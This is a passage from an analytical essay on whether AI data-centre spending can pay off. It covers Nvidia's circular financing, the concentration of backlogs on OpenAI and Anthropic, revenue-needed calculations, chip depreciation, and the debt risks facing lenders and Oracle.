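Text also uses very little network capacity. At about four bytes per token, the 2.8 quadrillion tokens that one of the world's largest AI services handled in three months come to 11 petabytes, roughly the data in five million hours of high-definition video. AI's demand for networks comes mainly from the links between chips and between data centres, which public traffic figures largely miss. Such figures mattered more in the telecoms boom of the 1990s, when exaggerated claims about traffic encouraged companies to lay cable.

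### Chip rents and empty buildings

The hourly rent for an AI chip is a better sign of scarcity, because owners cut their prices when chips sit idle. But the rent on an old chip can also fall because newer chips do the same work for less money. If a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does three times the work of an old one, the old one has to rent for $2 to compete. An owner who was charging $3 loses a third of that income even if demand has not fallen.

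Rents on short deals are also a poor guide to the long contracts under which the labs get most of their computing. But Anthropic's $5 billion of costly short-notice rentals in the third quarter suggests that spare chips were hard to find last summer. Nvidia's promises to buy computing capacity from some of its customers can hold rents up too.

Vacancy rates, which measure the share of data-centre space without a tenant, can mislead in the opposite direction. Tenants often sign a lease before the building exists, so it opens full. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that seven large technology companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had yet to begin. A low vacancy rate shows that tenants expected to need the space when they signed, but they may be wrong or unable to pay. For example, if one lab leases 60% of a site and other tenants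 lease 35%, the vacancy rate is 5%, but it rises to 65% if the lab fails.

### How much of the backlog rests on two labs

Contracted backlog, the value of what customers have signed for but not yet received, seems firmer than any of these measures. CoreWeave's was $132.5 billion at the end of September, according to *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026). Customers had paid about $10 billion of that in advance, which is good evidence that they want the capacity. Collecting the rest depends on whether they can still pay when the bills arrive.

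The largest bills will go to two companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing, of which OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, has signed for $70.9 billion. Three suppliers hold more than half of the total:

| Supplier | AI computing contracts | Part owed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
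|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | All of it, from OpenAI |
| Microsoft | About $300 billion | At least $250 billion, from OpenAI |
| Amazon | $248 billion | All of it, from both labs |

The two labs therefore account for at least 94% of the value of these three suppliers' AI contracts. Their share of the suppliers' whole backlog is lower, because ordinary cloud customers sign long contracts too. The totals count deals for "up to" a certain amount at their maximum, so actual spending could be smaller.

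Anthropic's filing gives a higher figure than the tracker. According to Francis in *Is there an AI bubble?*, the filing lists $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half due before the end of 2030. The total is about 11 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $65 for every dollar of future purchases that its customers have promised.

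Anthropic can't easily back out of its computing contracts. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of them as non-cancellable, including deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic must pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the computing. Anthropic could end those three deals if the supplier seriously broke the contract. OpenAI has made no public filing, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. Its contracts total $730.4 billion, nearly 15 times its annualised revenue.

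Some smaller suppliers depend on the labs even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that one commitment to the neocloud Nscale was worth 3,133 times a year's revenue. Established neoclouds also rely on a few buyers. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that a single customer provided 30% of CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue and 33% of its rival Nebius's.

Investors seem well aware of this dependence. On 8 October, after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $50 billion instead of $70 billion, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's 6% during the day. The shares fell even though the two figures differed only in how they counted partner sales.

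Adding up backlogs along the supply chain counts the same demand several times. OpenAI's contract with Oracle appears in Oracle's backlog. Oracle then orders chips, which adds to Nvidia's backlog, and Nvidia orders memory, which adds to the memory makers' backlogs. All of these backlogs may depend on one forecast of OpenAI's sales.

### One dollar from Nvidia and back

A single dollar can show how circular financing works. Suppose Nvidia buys $1 of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends the dollar on computing from a neocloud. The neocloud spends 60 cents of it on Nvidia chips, which cost Nvidia 15 cents to make and should last five years. It spends the other 40 cents on power, buildings and wages.

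| Step | Nvidia's books | Lab's books | Neocloud's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the lab's shares | $1 of cash becomes $1 of shares; no expense | $1 of new capital; no revenue | – |
| The lab rents computing | – | $1 expense | $1 revenue |
| The neocloud buys chips | 60 cents revenue, 45 cents profit | – | 60 cents of equipment, written off at 12 cents a year |

The neocloud and Nvidia have together reported $1.60 of revenue, and no customer outside the industry has paid anything. Nobody has broken an accounting rule. Nvidia reports a profit of 45 cents, although it has paid out 55 cents more than it has received. In return, it holds shares in the lab. These may turn out to be a good investment if the lab finds enough customers, but if the lab fails, Nvidia loses the 55 cents and the chip sales that the lab supported also stop.

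Borrowing makes the loop larger. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh explains that lenders rarely finance the whole cost of a neocloud's chips, and that Nvidia's investment helps to cover the rest. If $1 from Nvidia persuades lenders to add $3, the neocloud can buy $4 of chips. Nvidia then receives four times what it invested, mostly from the lenders' money.

A guarantee can have the same effect without Nvidia paying any cash upfront. For example, Nvidia promises to pay a landlord if a tenant defaults. Chip makers also guarantee the future resale value of chips used as collateral for loans, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. The Fed warned that such companies could be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance-sheet debts suggest.

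### Nvidia's deals and the November pullback

*Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) reports that Nvidia has made at least 293 deals since 2023 and built an investment portfolio worth more than $100 billion, including 10% of CoreWeave. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company spent that amount on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier.

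Nvidia had also guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations and made $32 billion of future commitments to neoclouds. The PORTS-Pike data centre in Ohio accounts for $105 billion of the guarantees. OpenAI is leasing the site and has promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. In July, news reports had put Nvidia's financing for OpenAI at $600 billion, so announced sums are a poor guide to the amounts in signed contracts.

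Nvidia's revenue over the same nine months was at least $287 billion. If every dollar it spent on shares in other companies had come back as chip orders, those orders would have made up about a fifth of its sales. The fraction could be higher if those companies borrowed on top of Nvidia's money, but some of them don't buy chips. The labs' contracts with the large cloud companies probably matter more to Nvidia's sales than its own investments do.

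The equity analyst James Kisner calls Nvidia "double exposed", because a slump in AI spending would hurt both its chip sales and the value of its investments. Nvidia had begun to reduce the risk before Huang resigned. In August it cut its support for OpenAI's Ohio lease after Colette Kress, the finance chief, became sceptical, and it paused some other deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026). In October, Huang told the heads of neoclouds to make their customers pay in advance.

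Kress, then interim chief executive, set out stricter terms on 17 November. *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that the OpenAI guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Kress said Nvidia would still help finance suppliers that needed capital to expand and, after close study, a few customers' data centres. Huang, who made the deals but also started the pullback, is now back in charge, so it's unclear which way the policy will go.

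The neoclouds will now have to show that they can raise money without so much help. In October, Firmus, an Australian neocloud, dropped a plan to raise as much as $5.5 billion on the stock market because too few global investors wanted the shares. Nvidia then discussed investing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Dina's *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’* (2026). One pension fund's investment chief said Firmus had a compelling story but not a compelling valuation, so the failure is better evidence about the price of the shares than about demand for its chips.

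### Is Nvidia creating demand or relieving a shortage?

Nvidia's defenders point out that suppliers often finance their customers when capacity is short. A neocloud may have customers waiting but too short a record to borrow cheaply, while Nvidia has plenty of cash and knows the market. Nvidia's money lets the neocloud build sooner, and the customers' payments eventually repay Nvidia. Suppliers do this in ordinary times, but also in booms that end badly, as telecoms equipment makers did in the 1990s.

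The defence works only if customers outside the industry eventually pay. It also doesn't explain why Nvidia takes risks on weaker buyers. If chips are so scarce, Nvidia could sell them all to buyers with cash. Huang told the neocloud chiefs as much in October, saying "I don't even need you guys."

One explanation for Nvidia's financing is that the company is paying for market share. Large cloud companies are turning to other chips, including some they design themselves, and neoclouds are less likely to switch. OpenAI's promise to use only Nvidia equipment in Ohio fits this explanation. If so, the financing may affect whose chips customers buy more than how many they buy, and would be weaker evidence of a bubble in demand than the critics suggest.

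### Real scarcity and double ordering

Two facts point to a real shortage of computing. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year to $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals are stronger evidence, because a buyer pays extra only if it can't get enough any other way.

Memory is so scarce that Nvidia has reserved it far ahead. In August, Tom's Hardware reported that these commitments had reached $160 billion, in *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's commitments to all its suppliers had reached $390 billion by October. They were $50.3 billion a year earlier, according to a copy of Nvidia's results published by Boardroom Alpha, so they grew nearly eightfold while revenue doubled.

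But shortages also make buyers order more than they need. Suppose a neocloud needs 1,000 chips and its supplier is filling only half of each order, so the neocloud orders 2,000. The supplier sees twice the real demand and orders twice the memory it needs, and the memory maker plans a new factory. When the shortage eases, the neocloud cancels 1,000 chips, and the companies further up the supply chain have too much capacity.

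According to the Journal's report, Huang told his finance team in the summer that the big cloud companies' plans to use other chips had left Nvidia committed to buying more chip wafers and memory than it needed. The surplus may have been temporary, since Nvidia's supplier commitments kept growing and it raised its sales forecast for the next financial year in November. Still, the surplus shows that a company can have large supply commitments because it overestimated demand from its customers.

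The labs may also be over-ordering. Each fears that a rival with more computing will build a better model, so each has a reason to reserve more than it forecasts needing. Non-cancellable contracts discourage this, because a lab must pay for whatever it reserves. The main danger to Anthropic's suppliers is therefore that it runs short of money, which would take a serious fall in revenue or investor support. OpenAI's suppliers may also face a wave of cancellations, but outsiders cannot judge how likely that is until OpenAI publishes its contract terms.

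## How much must AI earn to repay the investment?

The labs have signed contracts worth more than $1 trillion with the companies that build data centres. A contract repays the builder only if the price covers equipment that goes out of date within a few years. Five companies do most of the building. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, compiled their capital spending from company filings and forecasts, in billions of dollars:

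| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. The same companies spent about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, mostly on ordinary cloud services, warehouses and offices.

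The 2026 total is already too low. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that by late October the four largest spenders expected to spend $720–740 billion. Oracle brings the total to about $800 billion. All four said they had set spending records or would spend more next year, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. Some costs may never appear in these figures. Meta, for example, will pay only 20% of the $41 billion cost of new data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will then rent them.

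Goldman Sachs expects these five companies and SpaceX to spend $1.73 trillion in 2026 and 2027, and another $4.14 trillion from 2028 to 2030, according to Wallstreetcn's *高盛测算* (2026), a Chinese summary of the bank's study.

The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. The four largest spenders' free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the 12 months to September from $209 billion a year earlier. Mark Zandi of Moody's says revenue can't keep paying for both the data centres and the returns that shareholders expect, as Pringle (2026) reported in *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*.

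### What $100 of equipment has to earn

A chip has to repay its price and earn a return before it becomes obsolete. If it brings in the same amount of cash, A, each year for n years, and investors require a yearly return of r, those payments are worth A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r today. Setting that equal to the cost, C, gives the cash needed each year:

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Banks use the same formula to set loan payments. Revenue must be higher than A because the owner also pays for power, staff and repairs. If m is the operating margin before depreciation (the share of revenue left after these running costs but before any charge for ageing equipment), the owner needs revenue of A/m each year.

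To recover the cost of $100 of equipment over a six-year life with a 10% annual return, the owner needs $22.96 a year (A). With a 50% margin, that requires about $46 of annual revenue.

| Useful life | Cash needed a year | Revenue needed at a 50% margin | At a 90% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40.21 | $80 | $45 |
| 5 years | $26.38 | $53 | $29 |
| 6 years | $22.96 | $46 | $26 |
| 15 years | $13.15 | $26 | $15 |

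The revenue needed depends much more on the chips' useful life and the margin than on the required return. Raising the return from 10% to 12% increases the annual revenue needed from a six-year chip by only 6%, while cutting the chip's life to three years increases it by 75%.

Buildings lower the revenue needed because they last longer than servers. Alphabet said that 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, whose parts last between seven and 40 years. If the buildings last 20 years on average, $100 of this spending requires $38 of revenue a year instead of $46. If the servers last only three years, the figure rises to $60.

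### Bernstein and Cummings's trillion-dollar gap

Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, took the AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX as given and calculated how much revenue would repay it. In one version, the companies earn just enough to give their lenders and shareholders the average return those investors require. In the other, AI has to be as profitable as the companies' existing businesses.

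By September, the six companies had spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in AI revenue. To justify that spending, they would need $2.4 trillion to $3.8 trillion in AI revenue over the next six years. That includes $520 billion to $850 billion in the first year, about three to four and a half times what they earned this year. The $100 example gives a similar answer, since $1.2 trillion of equipment would need to earn about $550 billion a year, or $3.3 trillion over six years.

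The gap of nearly $1 trillion between spending and revenue looks worse than it is because much of the equipment is new. The five companies in the table spent $607 billion in 2024 and 2025, so roughly half of the $1.2 trillion must date from 2026, and many of the chips bought that year have barely been used.

It is fairer to compare this year's revenue with what the older equipment needs to earn. Bernstein and Cummings's ratios imply AI revenue of about $180 billion this year. If the five companies would have spent $150 billion a year without AI, they spent about $307 billion on AI in 2024 and 2025. To repay that, they would need $141 billion of revenue a year, which they are already earning, though some of the revenue comes from newer machines. If all $607 billion they spent in those years was for AI, they would need $279 billion a year and are about a third short.

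Goldman Sachs takes the more favourable view of the early spending. JRJ's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026), another Chinese summary, reports the bank's view that investors broadly agree the spending of 2023 to 2025 can earn good returns, perhaps better than they had expected. They now disagree about the much larger sums that follow.

Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the six companies will spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030. To repay it, they would need between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. Even the lower figure roughly equals what they earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

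These totals are what the companies would have to earn to justify their plans, not forecasts of losses. If revenue disappoints, the companies can build less, which will reduce the amount they need to earn. But they can't cancel everything. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and Goldman Sachs counts about $3 trillion of commitments across the industry that are not yet on balance sheets.

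Cummings expects AI to eventually produce trillions of dollars of profit, but not on the "super-accelerated timeline" that the investment requires (Peck, 2026, *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*).

### Do independent estimates agree?

Callum Williams of The Economist compared several researchers' estimates of the revenue needed, which fall between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion a year by 2030. Bernstein and Cummings take this as a sign of growing consensus.

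The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. If the builders spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030 and all the equipment still works at the end, the $100 example implies that AI must earn $2.6 trillion a year. Anyone who starts from similar spending plans and assumes that chips last about six years will get a similar result. The estimates could all be wrong if the plans change or chips last half as long.

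Researchers also disagree about how much AI earns now. Bernstein and Cummings say the 2030 figure is five to six times current revenue, on the broadest assumptions. That implies nearly $500 billion a year today, yet their earlier study counted only $277 billion since 2024. The broader count must include sales that the earlier one left out.

The consulting firm Bain has a much higher estimate, that AI must earn $6 trillion a year by 2031. That estimate is based on AI spending that is heading toward $1.5 trillion a year, according to Udinmwen's *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (2026). Existing uses of AI could supply only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of the revenue, according to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*. New products, autonomous systems and robots would have to supply the rest. Bain's own account, Quinn's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund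 AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (2026), argues that higher productivity alone won't be enough.

Bain's $6 trillion is four times the yearly spending. Its 2025 report used the same ratio, with $500 billion of spending and $2 trillion of revenue by 2030, as Singh reported in *AI demand could push data centre spend to USD 500 billion*. The $100 example implies a lower figure. A company that spends $1.5 trillion every year on equipment that lasts six years would eventually have $9 trillion of it in use and need about $4.1 trillion of revenue.

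Critics have pointed to a revenue shortfall for years, and it has grown with the spending. Axios' *AI's problem* (2024) described a $500 billion gap between that year's investment and the revenue needed to repay it. Bain put the shortfall at $800 billion a year in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025). By Bain's latest figures, the shortfall is more than $4 trillion a year. AI revenue has grown several times over since the 2024 warning, but each year's spending has needed more revenue to repay it.

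Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar the companies invest just breaks even, and calculate that the AI industry must become about 2.7 times more productive to make 2027's spending worthwhile. In their most moderate scenario, that adds five percentage points to US economic growth by 2030, roughly ten times what studies of individual work tasks suggest. Because their method assumes that the companies are investing sensibly, it can show what the companies must believe but can't test whether the investment is sensible.

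### Goldman Sachs's more hopeful calculation

Eric Sheridan's team at Goldman Sachs makes the most detailed case that the investment can pay off. The team covers the same six companies as Bernstein and Cummings, but only the $1.73 trillion that those companies plan to spend in 2026 and 2027. It assumes that 70% of this goes on computing equipment that lasts five years and 30% on land and buildings that last 15. It sets a target return of 15% after tax.

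The yearly revenue needed from 2028 to 2030 has three parts:

| Part | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Loss of value of equipment and buildings | $276 billion |
| Profit before tax for a 15% return | $164 billion |
| Running costs | About $34 billion |
| Revenue needed | About $474 billion |

Over three years, that comes to $1.42 trillion. The companies would need about $920 billion just to recover their investment. Another Goldman analyst, Ryan Hammond, puts break-even at a similar $300 billion a year, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). The bank says current AI revenue is below that level.

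Goldman's answer is so much lower than Bernstein and Cummings's partly because it leaves out the $4.14 trillion planned for 2028 to 2030. It also assumes very low running costs, about $836 million a year per gigawatt of capacity, which leaves a margin before depreciation of about 93%. That margin may be realistic for a company that rents out bare machines on long contracts, but cloud companies also pay for software, sales staff and support. At a 50% margin, they would need about $880 billion a year in revenue to produce the same cash.

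Sheridan's team takes reassurance from the contracted backlog of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which came to $1.69 trillion in mid-2026. The three companies would need only 59% of it to meet their targets, but at a 50% margin they would need more than all of it. Collecting the backlog also depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic.

The optimists' better argument is the price of renting chips. To meet Goldman's target, each gigawatt must earn $11.6 billion a year. Morgan Stanley estimates that a gigawatt of rented chips earns about $22.9 billion, a return of about 31%. If rents stay near that level, the companies will easily beat Goldman's target.

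Joachim Klement, a strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Data-center reality check could slam brakes on AI earnings boom* (2026), he estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity brings in only $10 billion to $12 billion a year and costs $80 billion to $100 billion to build, whereas Goldman assumes it costs $42 billion. On Klement's figures, recovering the building cost would take eight to ten years, even with no running costs.

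Klement's comparison is harsh because it sets a cost that Nvidia's Huang said data centres "could soon reach" against an estimate of current income. The more expensive chips should do more work and earn more. Still, a gigawatt of capacity costing $90 billion would need to generate about $21 billion of cash a year to return 10% annually over six years. Morgan Stanley's rent figure would just cover that, but Klement's income estimate would cover only about half.

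| Estimate | Spending it covers | Main assumption | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and Cummings | Six companies, to 2030 | Chips earn for five to six years | $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years |
| Williams's comparison | Large builders, to 2030 | Varies by author | $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, Sheridan | Six companies, 2026–27 only | 15% return and very low running costs | About $470 billion a year |
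| Goldman Sachs, Hammond | Largest US builders | No profit | About $300 billion a year |
| Bain | About $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | Revenue is four times spending | $6 trillion a year |

### How long does a chip stay useful?

In Goldman's calculation, the yearly loss of value is the largest cost, so the result depends on how long chips last. If they earned money for three years instead of five, the revenue needed would rise from about $474 billion to about $635 billion a year. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025), Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, expects chips to become economically obsolete within two or three years and concludes that the investment can't pay off. Storm also predicted that the cost of running models would keep rising faster than revenue. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 contradict that prediction, but Storm could still be right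 about how long chips last.

The dispute began over accounting. Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over the years they expect it to be useful. A $100 chip costs $16.67 a year over six years or $33.33 a year over three, so the longer schedule raises reported profit by $16.67 in each of the first three years. If the chip turns out to be worthless after three years, a company on the six-year schedule has to write off the remaining $50 at once.

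*This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, an investor's blog post, estimates that companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, published the same figure in November 2025 and accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits. Nvidia replied that its customers' depreciation schedules of four to six years match how long they use its chips. Alphabet still uses a six-year schedule.

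Another accounting rule raises today's reported profits. *Red Teaming The AI Investment Thesis* explains that Nvidia records a sale when it delivers its chips, but the buyer doesn't start depreciating them until it switches them on. Chips waiting for a building or a power connection therefore don't reduce the buyer's reported profits, but each year of delay adds 10% to the revenue needed later to repay investors.

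Both sides of the chip dispute could be right, because a chip may keep running for six years while newer chips push its rent down. If its revenue falls by a quarter each year, $100 of equipment needs to earn about $78 in its first year for a 10% return at a 50% margin. That is almost as much as it would need to earn each year if its revenue stayed level but it lasted only three years. In its sixth year it would earn only $18, although it would still be in use.

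The test is therefore how fast rents on old chips fall. Goldman said in September that computing was selling well above the bank's long-run price assumption, but that prices had come under some downward pressure. The chip shortage keeps old chips valuable for now, so current rents are a poor guide to what those chips will earn once supply catches up.

The investment firm Research Affiliates describes much AI spending as "capital churn", because companies must replace equipment so often that the spending adds little to their lasting stock. It also argues that overspending can be rational for a company that fears falling behind more than it fears losing money. If so, companies' willingness to spend is weak evidence that they expect each data centre to pay for itself.

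### Gains in advertising and search

Some of the return on AI never appears as AI revenue. If a better model helps Meta choose advertisements that people click on, Meta records the gain as advertising sales. Estimates that count only AI products exclude this gain. Bernstein and Cummings accept that the big companies' other businesses make AI's contribution hard to measure.

The gain would have to be large. Meta plans to spend about $140 billion in 2026, and to earn a 10% return over six years it would need $32 billion of cash a year from that spending. Extra advertising costs little to deliver, so a margin of 80% is plausible, and at that margin Meta would need $40 billion of extra sales a year. Its advertising sales are $200 billion, so it would have to sell 20% more than it would have without the investment. Another year of similar spending would require a further gain of similar size.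 Nobody outside Meta can observe what it would have sold without the investment, so this defence is hard to prove or refute.

Amazon told investors that customers who buy AI also buy more of its ordinary computing and storage. It said its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue in five to ten years. Amazon accounts for about a quarter of the spending in Goldman's study, so its share of the $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion needed by 2030 would be roughly $600 billion to $740 billion. It could come close to that amount if its cloud business reached $1 trillion in five years, but ten years would be far too late for chips bought before 2030.

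### Revenue counted twice

Some of the revenue in these comparisons comes from the AI industry itself. Bernstein and Cummings note that the companies would need even more future revenue excluding their sales to labs they partly own. Klement cites a study by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The study traced over half of the hyperscalers' 2025 revenue, and almost all of the chip makers', to circular financing. The hyperscaler figure is surprisingly high for companies that earn so much from advertising and shopping, and probably includes many indirect links.

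Adding labs' sales to cloud companies' sales counts the same money twice, as adding up backlogs does. Customers would have to pay the labs more than the builders need, because the labs have other costs. Anthropic earned $1.72 in the third quarter for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, if the builders needed $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year and all of it came through labs, customers would have to pay the labs $4.1 trillion to $5.2 trillion a year. The true figure would be lower because the builders also sell AI directly.

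Current spending on coding tools could not support the investment on its own. The $34 billion that Menlo says businesses spend on them is just over 1% of the lower estimate of the revenue needed in 2030. If coding kept its present share of business AI spending, about 19%, customers would need to spend roughly $460 billion to $580 billion a year on it to meet the 2030 estimates, even if the builders received every dollar.

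Spread over 30 million programmers, that would be about $1,300 to $1,600 a month each. An employer that pays $100 an hour would need to save 13 to 16 hours of each programmer's time a month to cover this, well within the 38 hours implied by Microsoft's 24% gain. An employer that pays $25 an hour would need 52 to 64 hours, more than the tools have been shown to save.

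## Who would lose money if the revenue fell short?

Shareholders would lose first, because a company has to pay its lenders before its shareholders get anything. Lenders would lose money too if the losses exceeded the shareholders' stake. Whether a fall in AI shares stays a correction or grows into a financial crisis therefore depends largely on how much of the boom is financed with debt.

### Why borrowing makes a fall worse

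The overbuilt data centre described earlier cost $10 billion but is worth only $7.6 billion, because it earns $2 billion a year for five years. An owner who paid cash has lost $2.4 billion, but still collects the rent and can't be forced to sell.

An owner who borrowed $9 billion at 10% has to repay about $2.4 billion a year, which is more than the rent. The owner defaults, and the lender takes over a building worth $7.6 billion and loses $1.4 billion. If the lender had put up only $1 billion of its own money and borrowed the other $8 billion, the loss would wipe it out and leave its creditors $400 million short.

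Lenders close to that point sell other assets and stop making new loans, even to firms that have nothing to do with AI. If several of them try to sell data centres at once, the buildings sell for less than $7.6 billion and the losses grow. A fall in share prices causes this only if somebody has borrowed against the shares.

### From cash flow to bonds

The largest builders paid for most of their early AI spending out of their own profits. By October 2026, The Next Web reported, the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so both had to draw on savings or raise money from outside. The Bank of England had already predicted in December 2025 that large technology firms would raise about half the money for AI infrastructure externally, mostly as debt, according to Newswav.

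The Bank of England now estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is about 8% of all bonds from companies rated investment grade, the rating for safer borrowers.

The Federal Reserve, which counts more kinds of borrower, found that debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. According to Lichtenberg, this debt made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023.

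These bonds are a small burden for the strongest companies. At 6% interest, $305 billion of debt costs about $18 billion a year. The four largest builders' operations bring in more than $400 billion a year before capital spending.

### Leases, guarantees and separate companies

The hyperscalers have promised far more than they have borrowed. The Fed counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. These come on top of the $1 trillion of leases yet to begin. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together at more than $4 trillion.

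Neither total is a forecast of losses. The Fed adds up future payments without discounting them, so a lease costing $10 billion a year for 15 years counts as $150 billion, although at a 10% discount rate those payments are worth $76 billion today. The tenant also gets the use of the building in return.

Many of these promises support special purpose vehicles, separate companies that exist only to own a particular data centre. A hyperscaler signs a lease with the vehicle, lenders finance construction because they trust the tenant, and the vehicle owes the debt. Meta's deals to rent data centres in Louisiana and Texas have a similar purpose.

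The tenant may also guarantee the building's value at the end of the lease. Suppose a vehicle borrows $9 billion to build a $10 billion data centre, and the tenant signs a four-year lease and guarantees that the building will be worth at least $7 billion when it ends. If the tenant leaves and the building sells for $4 billion, the tenant owes $3 billion. The guarantee costs nothing while data centres are scarce, but in a glut many buildings would lose value together and many guarantees would fall due at once.

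Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that the opacity of these arrangements "can exacerbate selloffs" because investors can't tell who holds the risk. According to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), circular financing also makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. A lender may therefore not know how much a borrower has promised or how much its customers really want.

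### Savers, insurers and banks

The Fed found that the riskier parts of data-centre debt belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds, which are investment funds that make loans in place of banks. In *After the AI Crash*, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator points out that much of this money belongs to the public, through pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts.

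Savers also own the shares, and Ramzanali puts the seven largest technology companies at 35% of the US stock market. If the price of those companies' shares halved and the rest of the market stayed the same, a saver with $100,000 in an index fund would lose $17,500. Baker says people with annuities, which are insurance policies that pay an income, could also be affected because some insurers hold both the shares and the debt of AI companies. Annuity holders are better protected than index fund owners, since the insurer has to keep paying them unless it fails.

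Private credit funds make loans that last for years, but many let investors withdraw money every few months. If too many investors ask at once, a fund must either sell loans cheaply or limit withdrawals. According to 樊's summary of the Fed report, some funds were already limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more than they put in.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. Some are trying to reduce it. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) mentions reports that Citi and JPMorgan are offering portfolios of AI loans to other investors. Selling a loan moves the risk to the buyer, but if the buyer is a private credit fund that borrows from banks, part of the risk returns to the banks.

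### Oracle, one step above junk

Oracle has no other business large enough to pay for its data centres. Its total debt is $125.3 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its leases on data centres yet to open have grown from $260 billion at the end of its last financial year to $288 billion. In the first quarter of the current financial year, it spent $28.5 billion on capital projects and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. Managers don't expect that to turn positive until the second half of the financial year ending in May 2028.

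In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so one more cut would force them to sell at whatever price they could get. Dubitsky (2026) argues in *AI Patient Zero* that Oracle deserves a rating six steps lower, and that about 45% of the $664 billion in contracts its customers have signed depends on OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on its data centres.

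Dubitsky has warned about Oracle since 2025 and is hardly neutral, but bond investors have moved towards his view. On 4 December, Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Oracle raised $43 billion for AI last year, and borrowing the same amount again at 8.47% would add $3.6 billion a year in interest.

The price of insurance against default rose too. A buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years cost less than $60,000 a year in November 2025 and about $385,000 a year on 4 December 2026.

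A premium also implies a chance of default:

Chance of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5s/L)

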